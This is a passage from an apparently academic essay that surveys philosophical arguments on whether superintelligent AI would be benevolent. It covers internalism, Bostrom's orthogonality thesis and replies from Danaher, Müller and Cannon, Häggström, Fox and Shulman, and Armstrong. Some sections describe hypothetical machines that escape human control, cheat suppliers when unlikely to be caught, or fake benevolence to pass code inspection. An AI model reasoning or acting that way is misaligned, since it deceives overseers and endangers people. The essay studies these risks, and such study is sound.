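Pearce granted that intelligence and benevolence seem unrelated at first. Some sociopaths do well on intelligence tests, and they know that their victims suffer. He answered that their knowledge is incomplete. A sociopath can say that his victim is in pain and predict what she will do about it, but he fails to represent what the pain is like for her. Pearce considered this an intellectual failure, because her pain is as much a part of the world as any physical object. He thought ordinary people have the same defect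 to a lesser degree.

Pearce based his model of a better mind on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel on their own bodies what they see happening to someone else's. A person who felt every cut she inflicted would not cut people for fun. Pearce imagined a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a far more developed form of this ability. It would understand each person's thoughts and feelings better than that person does, and so could not wantonly hurt anyone.

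This argument is better than it may sound. Humeans usually reply that a machine could know all about suffering without wanting to prevent it, but Pearce can answer that such a machine does not know all about suffering. Pain is also the best example for someone who thinks that knowledge can motivate, because a man with his hand on a hot stove does not seem to need a further desire to have a motive to move it. Some virtue theorists hold a similar view of morality, that only a particularly full understanding of a situation is certain to motivate.

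But feeling someone else's pain gives a person a motive to stop feeling it, which is not always a motive to help. A mirror-touch synaesthete can look away instead of helping. A machine could switch the ability off. Pearce might object that it would then understand less, but a paperclip maximiser could accept that loss because it values knowledge only as a means of making paperclips. It might also learn what it needed to know about pain from how people behave, as a vet learns to treat animals whose sensations she has never had.

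It is also unclear why full understanding should favour kindness. A machine that represented every point of view from the inside would represent the torturer's enjoyment as well as the victim's agony, and would need some way to decide between them. Pearce says full-spectrum superintelligence includes a standard for telling the important from the trivial. If that standard ranks agony above a torturer's amusement, he has put part of morality into his definition of intelligence. Chalmers suspected Kant of doing the same with the word "rational".

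Pearce did not apply the argument to digital computers, which he thought are not conscious and cannot become so. He therefore offered no assurance that the kind of machine that worried most people in the debate would be benevolent. He accepted that people might program such a machine to convert the world's matter into pure bliss or pure misery, and that it would do either without any insight into what it was doing. For the same reason, he expected computers to be poor at understanding people and therefore easier to outwit, though he admitted that this argument was not decisive.

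### The amoralist

A standard externalist counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who seems to understand morality fully but is not moved by it. Bromwich discusses an example from Richard Joyce, the Marquis de Sade's character Eugénie, who had a careful moral upbringing before two libertines corrupted her. She still calls charity good and debauchery wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and drawn to what she calls wicked. Many philosophers find it hard to believe in anyone so evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more ordinary case, a woman who has spent 20 years helping the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she is not depressed and still sincerely judges that she morally ought to continue.

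Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, are real-life amoralists and so a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They reason normally about moral questions and reach normal conclusions, but often fail to act on them. They also lack the change in the skin's electrical conductance that emotionally charged stimuli produce in other people, which Roskies took as evidence that they have no motivation. Her critics replied that these patients are motivated, or that they do not make genuine moral judgements. A missing skin response is weak evidence that somebody has no motive at all.

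R. M. Hare thought that amoralists use moral words in "inverted commas". When an unrepentant criminal hopes for a lighter sentence and tells the judge that he knows what he did was wrong, he may mean only that other people call that sort of thing wrong. An atheist who studies religious law can say which foods are unclean without thinking that anyone ought to avoid them. It is natural to understand a paperclip maximiser that writes about ethics in the same way. If it told people that they were all mistaken in thinking an act was permissible, it might mean instead that they would call the act wrong if they thought about it for long enough.

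Bromwich defends internalism without trying to explain what is wrong with the amoralist. She argues that externalists confuse understanding a concept with applying it correctly. Her example comes from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man, whom she names Albert, can pick out sofas as well as anyone, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects and that most of them would collapse if anyone sat on them. He applies the word correctly but does not understand what a sofa is. In the same way, someone might sort right acts from wrong ones without understanding what makes either judgement a moral one.

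Bromwich's example shows that people can apply a word correctly without fully understanding it, but not that a person unmoved by morality must be failing to understand something. Albert says odd things about sofas, whereas an amoralist, as she admits, may have nothing odd to say about morality. She aims only to deny externalists an easy victory, and she seems to succeed.

### What a moral judgement is and what a machine will do

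Dung grants the strong version of internalism for the sake of argument. He then points out that it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements cause. Necessarily, every widow has been married, but a woman can learn everything that widows know without ever having married. Similarly, even if every moral judgement necessarily comes with a motive, internalists cannot infer that a machine will acquire the motive by learning everything that moral people know.

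Suppose a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Strong internalism is compatible with this. It implies only that the machine's announcement did not express a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, is not comforting.

Häggström's argument faces a dilemma about what it means to know that killing is wrong. If knowing this includes having a motive not to kill, a machine may lack the motive, and therefore the knowledge, however intelligent it is. Otherwise, the machine may know that killing is wrong and not care. The argument seems to work only if "know" changes meaning between the premise about what intelligent agents can learn and the premise about what they will do.

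Some internalists openly accept Dung's picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Tresan holds that a belief counts as moral only if motivation accompanies it. Similarly, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could have caused an identical burn. A machine could therefore have a belief that matched a person's moral belief in everything but the accompanying motivation, and that belief would not count as moral. Tresan has also considered a communal version, in which beliefs count as moral if beliefs with the same content motivate people in the believer's community. On that version, a machine in such a community could make genuine moral judgements without being motivated by any of them.

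Dung's reply works less well against philosophers who think that moral understanding produces a motive. For them, grasping why killing is wrong produces a motive not to kill, just as grasping that a building is on fire may produce fear. They could add that a machine without this motive lacks an understanding so important that the machine does not count as superintelligent. They can use the word that way, but Chalmers defined superintelligence by behaviour. The missing understanding need not show in what the machine says or how well it plans, and may show only when the machine no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

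These philosophers' arguments are reassuring only if they show that nothing could become extremely good at reasoning about the world without also coming to care about morality. That is a claim about how minds develop, which an analysis of the word "judgement" cannot support. As Dung reports, Railton suggested in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that a machine may be excellent at telling right from wrong and still have no goal that this ability serves. Railton did not claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

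### The conditional version and the return to Kant

Smith thought he could keep all three of the claims that seem to conflict by making internalism conditional. On his account, a person who judges an act right believes, roughly, that she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational. A smoker might believe that she would want herself to quit if she were thinking clearly, yet have no desire to quit. This mismatch between her belief and her desires is irrational by her own standards. So a person who judges an act right will be motivated to do it insofar as she is rational. Her judgement is a belief, and she can hold it without the desire, but only if she is irrational.

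This is probably the most attractive form of internalism, because it allows for depressed and weak-willed people and still explains why motives usually follow moral judgements. It raises two difficulties when applied to a paperclip maximiser.

The machine first has to believe that it would want itself to spare people if it were fully rational. If Hume was right, that belief is false, because a fully rational paperclip maximiser would still want only paperclips. A superintelligence is better than people at avoiding false beliefs, so it would probably not hold this one. The belief is true only if full rationality would lead even a paperclip maximiser to want to spare people, which is close to the Kantian view that some ends are more rational than others.

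The machine also has to be rational in a way that brings its desires into line with such a belief. If being practically rational is just being good at choosing means to one's ends, the maximiser already qualifies. But it can believe that a fully rational version of itself would want something else and still go on making paperclips, without any mistake about how to get them. If being practically rational is wanting to do what one judges best, then a rational agent will want to do so by definition. Roskies complained that this makes internalism trivial, and it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be rational in that sense.

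Other conditions are no better for this purpose. A psychologically normal person may well feel some pull towards what she thinks is right, but "normal" presumably means normal for a human, which a superintelligence would hardly be. Some philosophers instead require the agent to be morally perceptive, but one would then have to show that intelligence brings moral perceptiveness.

An argument for benevolent superintelligence based on the conditional version therefore still depends on a Kantian view. Anyone who relies on it has to show that rationality favours moral ends and that a very intelligent machine would be rational in the required sense, and Chalmers had already doubted both claims.

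## Bostrom's reply that intelligence need not include full rationality

The Kantian and internalist arguments both depend on the claim that a very intelligent machine would also be rational in a demanding sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom replied that it need not be. His claim was about intelligence, which he defined so that a machine could have it whether or not Kant was right about reason.

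### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom thought that people underestimate how varied minds can be because they know only human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the artist had assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive. A machine could be stranger than an alien. Aliens would have evolved, so one might expect them to care about food, injury or their young, whereas a machine need not care about any of these for its own sake. Bostrom found it easy to conceive of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the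 island of Boracay.

The orthogonality thesis generalises from such cases. In Bostrom's words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He claimed that an agent could in principle have more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. We can also say that an agent has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and this may take some processing power. An intelligent machine that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions rules out the paperclip maximiser, which has a simple goal and good reason to stay intelligent.

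The thesis concerns which agents are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom added in a footnote that even if people knew how to build a superintelligence, it might not be easy in practice to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. To show that people should worry about paperclip maximisers, which could be possible but very unlikely, Bostrom needed further claims, such as his remark that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

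In his Kantian argument, by contrast, Chalmers asked only whether intelligence correlates with rationality. Most of the superintelligences that people are likely to build could turn out moral even if immoral ones are possible. Bostrom's thesis therefore contradicts the Kantian claim that no superintelligence could have an immoral final goal, but not the weaker claim that few would. The thesis is also no reason for despair, because it implies that a benevolent superintelligence is possible.

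### Rationality in a thicker sense

Bostrom stated the thesis in terms of intelligence because some philosophers use "rationality" for what he called a "normatively thicker" concept. In that sense, certain preferences make an agent irrational however well it plans. By "intelligence" he meant roughly instrumental rationality.

Bostrom could therefore accept Kant's view of reason and still hold that a paperclip maximiser may plan superbly. He gave moral realists a similar answer. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, an agent might plan perfectly yet lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for fully understanding those facts.

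Bostrom chose the thinner concept of intelligence because he wanted to predict what different systems would do. Whether their behaviour is rational or morally justified is a separate question, and a system whose behaviour is neither might still be very powerful.

### Three ways to do without Hume

If Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, a machine could acquire any number of moral beliefs and keep its goal. Bostrom welcomed this support but thought he did not need it, and he described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. John Danaher (2012), in the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, doubted all three.

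Bostrom's first suggestion is that an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. Danaher replied that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly, because they give a person a decisive reason to act. But a decisive reason is not always a strong motive, since people sometimes tell convenient lies that they think are wrong. A better objection, from a Kantian, is that Bostrom treats motives as forces and assumes that the strongest determines what the agent does. Kant thought that a rational agent decides which of its desires to act on, so their strength alone does not determine its action. Still, he admitted that people often let inclination prevail, and Bostrom's argument requires only that an agent that always does so is possible.

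The second suggestion is that a machine might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Danaher wondered what Bostrom could then mean by intelligence, since planning requires accurate beliefs about the world. Planning does require accurate beliefs about things like steel, but it is less clear that it requires moral beliefs, because a machine can plan around people by knowing what they think is wrong, without having any view about whether they are right. The suggestion fits poorly with Bostrom's 2003 claim that a superintelligence would answer ethical questions better than humans do. Perhaps the machine would never use this ability, or would give correct answers without holding the kind of belief that motivates.

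The third is that a machine's mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom added that, in that case, the thesis would hold if people could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher objected that this more or less restates the thesis, and he seems to be right. Still, optimisation need not involve beliefs, since natural selection has produced eyes and wings without any. But natural selection does not plan ahead, so it is a poor model for a superintelligence.

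### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Bostrom took his example of thick rationality from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about them in the normal way. If he had to choose on Monday between a pinprick on Wednesday and an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday, he would choose the operation. Parfit considered this attitude irrational, because a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

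Bostrom took no view on whether Parfit was right. He claimed only that the man in Parfit's example could be an excellent planner, and so very intelligent, even if he is insensitive to some objective reason. Danaher argued instead that if the example works, it works because someone with great skill at planning could not keep up this indifference.

This point has some merit. Suppose the man already has an appointment for the pinprick. On Monday he would pay a pound to have the operation instead, and on Tuesday morning, when he minds again, he would pay another pound to get the pinprick back. He ends up two pounds poorer with the appointment he started with. A good planner would foresee this, but he need not start caring about Tuesdays in response. He could refuse to pay on Monday, knowing that he would only change his mind, or he could arrange an operation that he cannot cancel, in which case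 his skill at planning makes his indifference worse for him.

Sharon Street defended such an agent in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, so she cannot easily say that the man makes a mistake if his values are coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, reports her argument and replies to it. Street pointed out that Parfit's man works against himself, since on other days he arranges to suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. She therefore described Indy, who does not care about pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. He bears it with detachment, as a Buddhist monk might bear hot coals, and perhaps does not really suffer. Indy seems much less irrational than Parfit's man. He would also keep his second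 pound, because on Tuesday he still would not mind the operation.

Chappell objected that Indy has an ordinary dislike of suffering and merely happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. To isolate the indifference, Chappell imagined a device that can make Indy believe it is Wednesday. Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will believe is a Wednesday and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the real Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the Tuesday, Chappell still considers him irrational.

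Street could answer that the second choice is bizarre but not a mistake by Indy's own standards. Chappell rejects this by appealing to an intuition that many people will share. But he does not claim that the choice is impossible, or that someone who made it would be bad at planning, so Bostrom does not need to take a side on whether Indy is irrational.

Even if Parfit was right, his example would do little to help a Kantian, who has to show that it is irrational to turn people into paperclips. Under the Critical Present-aim Theory, which Parfit developed in the same book, people have most reason to do what would best fulfil those of their present desires that are not irrational. Under this theory, it is not irrational to care more about oneself, the people one loves or one's own causes than about the best outcome for everyone. One can therefore consider indifference to Tuesdays irrational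 without considering selfishness irrational.

The example can also make people doubt Bostrom's thesis, because a sufficiently intelligent being might notice that nothing about Tuesdays justifies the indifference and drop it. The online essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the example to argue that people should not take the thesis for granted. Its writer thinks the thesis may well be true, and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

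### Whether the definition answers the Kantian

Danaher complained that Bostrom was playing "a dubious definitional game" when he set thick rationality aside. Danaher had a stake in the matter, because his doctoral thesis had tried to defend a constructivist view on which moral facts are built out of the basic elements of instrumental rationality. If that view is correct, the capacity to plan cannot be separated from morality.

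Chalmers had already doubted that intelligence must correlate with the kind of rationality Kant had in mind, and Bostrom's definition makes the two easy to distinguish. Bostrom was also justified in shifting the discussion from rationality to intelligence, because people were worried about what a superintelligence would do, and a paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous if every philosopher called it irrational.

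Bostrom's definition of intelligence cannot show that planning ability could reach a superhuman level without the rest of rationality, so it does not answer a Kantian who thinks this is impossible. Strength can be defined as the ability to lift weights, with no mention of muscle, but nobody can lift 300 kg without muscle. Kant thought that the reason people use in science and the reason they use in ethics are ultimately the same. If he was right, and a machine could not become extremely good at finding means without also learning to question its ends, then Bostrom's thesis is false however Bostrom defines intelligence.

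Danaher noticed that Bostrom mostly defended the thesis against objections and gave little positive argument for it. He also asked whether, if a system can be too unintelligent for some goals, it might also be too intelligent for others, perhaps trivial or inconsistent ones. The two cases do not seem parallel. Lack of memory explains why a simple system cannot have a complicated goal, but a superintelligence has plenty of memory for a simple one, so some other explanation would be needed. Kantians have one if their account of reason is correct, but whether it is correct is the original dispute.

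Danaher also suggested an argument in Bostrom's favor. Education often teaches people to question their assumptions and to see their projects as contingent. If nihilism is true and nothing matters, more intelligent beings might see this more clearly, and no goal would then be rationally required or forbidden. But he admitted that a nihilist could hardly have an *ultimate* goal, so the argument would support only a modified version of Bostrom's thesis.

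Danaher thought Bostrom could give up the thesis and still warn that superintelligent machines may be dangerous. The warning relies on another of Bostrom's claims, that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Danaher made an exception for the case in which intelligent agents all come to share certain moral beliefs, because their friendliness might then be guaranteed, as the Kantian hoped.

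### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a more precise complaint about the word "intelligence". They reconstructed the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

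Müller and Cannon thought both premises are true if one reads each charitably. But the first seems to be about general intelligence, the kind that humans have and a superintelligence would have more of, while the second is about instrumental intelligence. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid even if the premises are true. Müller and Cannon therefore tried using each meaning throughout the argument.

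If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, revise them on moral grounds and act on the result. Someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand might one day ask whether it was worth doing, and an intellect far beyond hers should be able to ask the same. Müller and Cannon went further, claiming that the orthogonality thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. This overstates Bostrom's claim. His thesis allows for a machine that reflects on its goal for centuries, as long as it could end up with the goal it started with. But they are right that he needs to explain why it would.

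If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The program AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. A dangerous successor would have to step outside the "frame" of the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compared a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They thought that a machine with the general's ability to change frames would have general intelligence, and saw no reason to assume it would never question its final goal.

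This example supports Bostrom's view better than theirs. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war. However wide her view of the battlefield, she has changed her mind only about the means, and nothing in the example leads her to ask whether the war is worth winning.

Müller and Cannon also imagined a greatly improved Go machine. They listed thoughts that people who warn about AI expect it to have, such as that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and thoughts that these people seem to assume it cannot have, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They considered the line between the two lists arbitrary. One thought on the second list is that stabbing a human hurts, and that the machine should therefore avoid it. The machine would certainly know that stabbing hurts, so the dispute is only over whether it would think it should avoid stabbing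 people. The line therefore separates predictions from evaluations, which makes it less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon thought.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström replied in the same year that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. To take over the world and fill it with paperclips, a machine has to be extremely good at achieving its goals, and instrumental intelligence is just the ability to achieve goals.

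Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He thought it might sometimes do so, though how often is an open question and may depend on its design. But he expected it to judge any proposed change by its existing goal, and so to change that goal only in unusual circumstances.

Häggström then distinguished two things that Müller and Cannon might mean by calling a thought accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may also be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligence can consider whatever people can. But greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a machine whose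 only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the killings would not affect its results, their utility is exactly zero, and the machine would be mistaken to think otherwise.

This is a good answer if words like "better" and "utility" always refer to the agent's own goals. A moral realist would say they can also refer to what is objectively good, in which case the machine has missed something. Häggström suspected that Müller and Cannon were realists, and he left the question open. His answer would fail if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true and any sufficiently intelligent being therefore did what is right. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admitted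 that this reply was a little circular, and, like Bostrom's reply to Kant, it relies on a definition.

Häggström also suggested that all intelligence is instrumental, since he could not think of a kind that would not serve some goal. This makes "intelligence" mean the same thing in both premises, but it creates a problem for Bostrom's answer to the Kantian. Thinking about what is worth wanting also serves a goal, which is to find out what is worth wanting. If such thinking counts as instrumental intelligence, a machine with enough instrumental intelligence may be sensitive to the reasons that Bostrom's definition was supposed to leave out.

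Häggström did not need to go that far. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in *virtually* all domains of interest, which leaves room for exceptions. In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, Armstrong similarly calls an AI superhuman if it would outdo the best human at all or almost all tasks, such as doing research, writing successful novels and running companies. Such a machine could escape human control with or without moral insight. The argument is valid if both premises use this meaning of intelligence, but the second premise may no longer be true.

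Müller and Cannon considered two ways to save it. The first is to say that any goal is as good as any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They thought that anyone who holds this view can call extinction a risk only by their own ethical standards, and cannot even discuss whether those standards are better than anyone else's. Häggström called this a straw man, because he is sceptical of moral realism yet argues about ethics almost every day. The second is to say that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and have no motive to change it. Müller and Cannon thought that this would need much more defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But a machine that pursued a goal it knew was wrong would be an example of what the thesis allows.

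There may be an intermediate possibility between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one can think of a machine's final goal as a point that moves as the machine revises it, and ask where the point could come to rest. It could rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would have to give the machine an initial goal close enough to a good resting place.

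## Arguments that intelligent agents with immoral goals can exist

Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves open whether a machine could become superintelligent without coming to care about morality. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three routes that might lead an intelligent machine to treat people well, and whether any of them would necessarily do so. Armstrong later took the opposite approach and described ways to build an intelligent machine with almost any goal.

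### Three routes to benevolence

A machine might cooperate with people because cooperation benefits it, adopt a lasting disposition to treat them well, or value their welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argued that these mechanisms are either insufficient or unlikely to work for a highly intelligent machine unless the right conditions hold and its designers plan for them.

A machine benefits from cooperating with people only while they can affect its plans. The transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (not Müller's co-author) heard Fox give a talk on the subject, and reports in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010) that Fox said this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, which people may be unable to do to a superintelligence. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could gain 100 tonnes of steel by cheating its suppliers, but would lose 1,000 tonnes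 if they found out and stopped trading with it. It will deal honestly if it thinks the chance of being found out is above one in ten. A more intelligent machine would hide its cheating better and need its suppliers less, so it would be less likely to be caught and would lose less if it were. Intelligence may therefore make a machine more cooperative up to a point and less cooperative after that.

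Fox gave the example of how people treat animals, particularly horses. A farmer has good reason to feed a plough horse well, but that reason disappears when he buys a tractor. Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But most of its members care about horses despite having nothing to gain from them. The movement is therefore evidence that intelligent beings can come to value others' welfare, not that cooperation is always in their interest.

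While it is still weak, a machine could also commit itself to treating people well. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people do better if they are disposed to keep their agreements, provided others can recognise that disposition. Similarly, if people could inspect a machine's code and gave power only to sincerely benevolent machines, a paperclip maximiser might do best by becoming benevolent, and might stay benevolent once it no longer needed anyone. But the inspectors would have to distinguish sincerity from a good imitation, and the machine would have to be unable to undo the change later. It would also choose the narrowest commitment that passed inspection, such as sparing people until it had a thousand factories. The inspectors could insist on more, but they would then be designing the machine's values.

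People sometimes come to value as an end what they first valued as a means. A child who shares her toys to please her parents may become an adult who is generous when nobody is watching. According to Cannon, Fox thought that a superintelligence would not change in this way because it would lack the competing goals that cause the change in people. Cannon considered this argument weak, since animals and even existing programs have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to the context. He seems right that designers might build a machine with less unified goals than a paperclip maximiser. But a machine with competing goals might still end up favouring paperclips over people.

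Fox also argued that most complex goals are incompatible with human welfare, because people could survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms. This would be alarming if designers picked goals at random, but people who choose deliberately can find rare options. Most books make sense, for example, although only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of letters do. A Kantian could also object that reason narrows the choice of goals.

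### Whether immoral machines would defeat themselves

Cannon agreed with Fox that people should engineer benevolence carefully instead of waiting for it to emerge, but he doubted that a superintelligence without it could last. A machine that pursued money or victory in war might destroy the conditions that make the pursuit possible, and he asked whether such a self-defeating machine would be superintelligent.

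A machine needs to preserve only what its own goal requires. A machine that wants money has a reason to keep people alive, because money is worthless if nobody is left to accept it. But a paperclip maximiser needs ore and electricity, not customers, and a machine that wants to win at chess can play against another program.

Cannon also doubted that an inflexible superintelligence could survive the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans more benevolent. He wondered whether a civilisation could survive long enough to become posthuman without becoming kinder. Perhaps it couldn't, if powerful technology destroys every society whose members treat one another badly. But a machine could inherit its builders' technology without their kindness. These pressures also work mainly on beings that need or fear one another, so they would hardly affect a machine much stronger than everyone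 else. Even if an immoral superintelligence eventually destroyed itself, it might destroy humanity first.

Mark Waser made a bolder claim in 2008. As Armstrong describes it, certain moralities are attractors, and any AI that starts with certain mild constraints will tend towards them. This is reassuring only if every superintelligence would start with those constraints. For instance, a machine might start with a desire for its goals to be consistent or well justified, and revise them until they were. A commenter in the online discussion of Armstrong's paper agreed that machines with such a desire would probably settle at an attractor, but thought that there are likely to be many attractors and that many machines would not have the desire.

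### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong posted a draft of his 2013 paper to the forum LessWrong in 2012. He wrote it for philosophers, and said in a note that he would count it a success if it made people argue for the claim that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality, instead of assuming it.

Armstrong used "intelligence" in roughly the same sense as Bostrom, and also called it "efficiency". He informally defined an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals.

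Armstrong said that Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally, and he excluded two kinds of goal. The first is any goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom's machine that wants to be stupid has such a goal, as does an agent that wants to impress people who prefer inefficient agents. An agent might also want to prove the Gödel sentence of its own more intelligent self, a true sentence which that self cannot prove, and it would lose any chance of success by becoming that self. The second kind is any goal too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. Armstrong did not exclude impossible goals, since an agent can try to prove that classical logic is inconsistent, as mathematicians occasionally have.

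The claim is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", except goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. These exceptions do not help a Kantian, because the goal of killing everyone is easy to describe and does not refer to the killer's intelligence.

A reader of the draft objected that there are uncountably many ways to rank states of the world from best to worst, while any language can describe only countably many of them. Almost all goals, in the mathematical sense of "almost all", therefore cannot be specified. The reader proposed instead that if an agent with goal G is possible, then so is a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G. This thesis fits the dispute better, since a Kantian can easily admit that simple machines may have immoral goals and deny only that they could keep those goals as they became more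 intelligent.

### From AIXI to a machine that could exist

Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives observations and rewards. It treats every computer program that fits its observations so far as a possible description of its environment, and gives a program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)). A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple descriptions count for more. AIXI then values each plan roughly as follows, and acts on the best one:

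value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (total reward from the plan if *q* is correct), summed over all such programs

The formula is the same whatever the reward is for. Someone could reward AIXI for curing diseases or for making paperclips, and it would plan equally well. Armstrong called it the theoretically best of all agents that maximise a reward. No computer can run it, and the computable approximations need incredible amounts of computing power, so he had to get from AIXI to something that could exist:

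1. An agent like AIXI could have almost any measurable goal G.
2. Suppose it had the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G.
3. It would use its vast intelligence to design the most effective machine possible.
4. So a highly intelligent machine with goal G could exist in our world.

Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer itself is impossible. But the last step of his argument assumes that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. Even a perfect designer can find only the best machine that can exist, so if the Kantian is right, it would have to settle for a fairly stupid paperclip maximiser. Armstrong partly admits this, since he says that the machine can exist *if* the designer can succeed.

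Kantians still have to explain why a machine with less computing power than AIXI would be more moral, since AIXI plans better than anything else and has no moral goals. One possible explanation is that AIXI does not need to think, because it can try everything. A machine with limited resources has to decide which questions are worth asking, and might then ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon would presumably say that AIXI has only instrumental intelligence, but they accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

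Readers of the draft found technical problems with the argument. The draft treated AIXI as able to maximise any utility function, but one reader pointed out that it maximises only a reward it receives through its senses. If AIXI gets a reward whenever a camera detects paperclips, it can do just as well by holding a photograph of paperclips up to the camera. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction, and the published paper refers to reward signals and measurable goals. The paper therefore gives less support to the claim that an ideal agent could care about paperclips themselves, but an agent that cares only about its reward is no more moral than one that cares about paperclips.

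Another reader doubted that the computable approximations would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. In the draft, the thesis "seems trivially true" of theoretical agents, but the published version omits the word "trivially."

### What someone who denies the thesis must accept

Armstrong then turned the argument round. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that there is some goal G of which all of the following are true:

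1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself.
5. The same holds for any society of aliens.
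6. No course of rewards could train an efficient intelligence to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one that did.

He called these extraordinarily strong claims, and added that the others all follow from the first and only show how strong it is. They are therefore not seven separate pieces of evidence, but people can use them to test the first claim against what they know about societies, training and evolution.

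Armstrong thought that the claim about what a human society could achieve goes against everything people know about human nature. It is hard to believe that a rich society could not make paperclips on a vast scale if it tried. He suggested that a powerful being might motivate people to design an algorithm by threatening to destroy everyone who failed. But people who made paperclips under such a threat would be doing so only to survive. One reader of the draft thought that the examples of human societies favour the other side, because a human society would accept very few goals for the long term.

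The same reader suggested a more modest way to deny the thesis. Perhaps efficient machines with immoral goals can exist but are unstable, so that if their values can drift at all, they soon drift towards the right ones. People would then get an immoral superintelligence only by trying to build one, not through bugs or ignorance. This is a better position for a Kantian, who would only have to claim that immoral machines would reason their way out of immorality, not that they are impossible to build. Armstrong replied that such arguments could wait until the foundations were secure, though he said he would see whether he could integrate drift better.

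### Human-level machines with immoral goals

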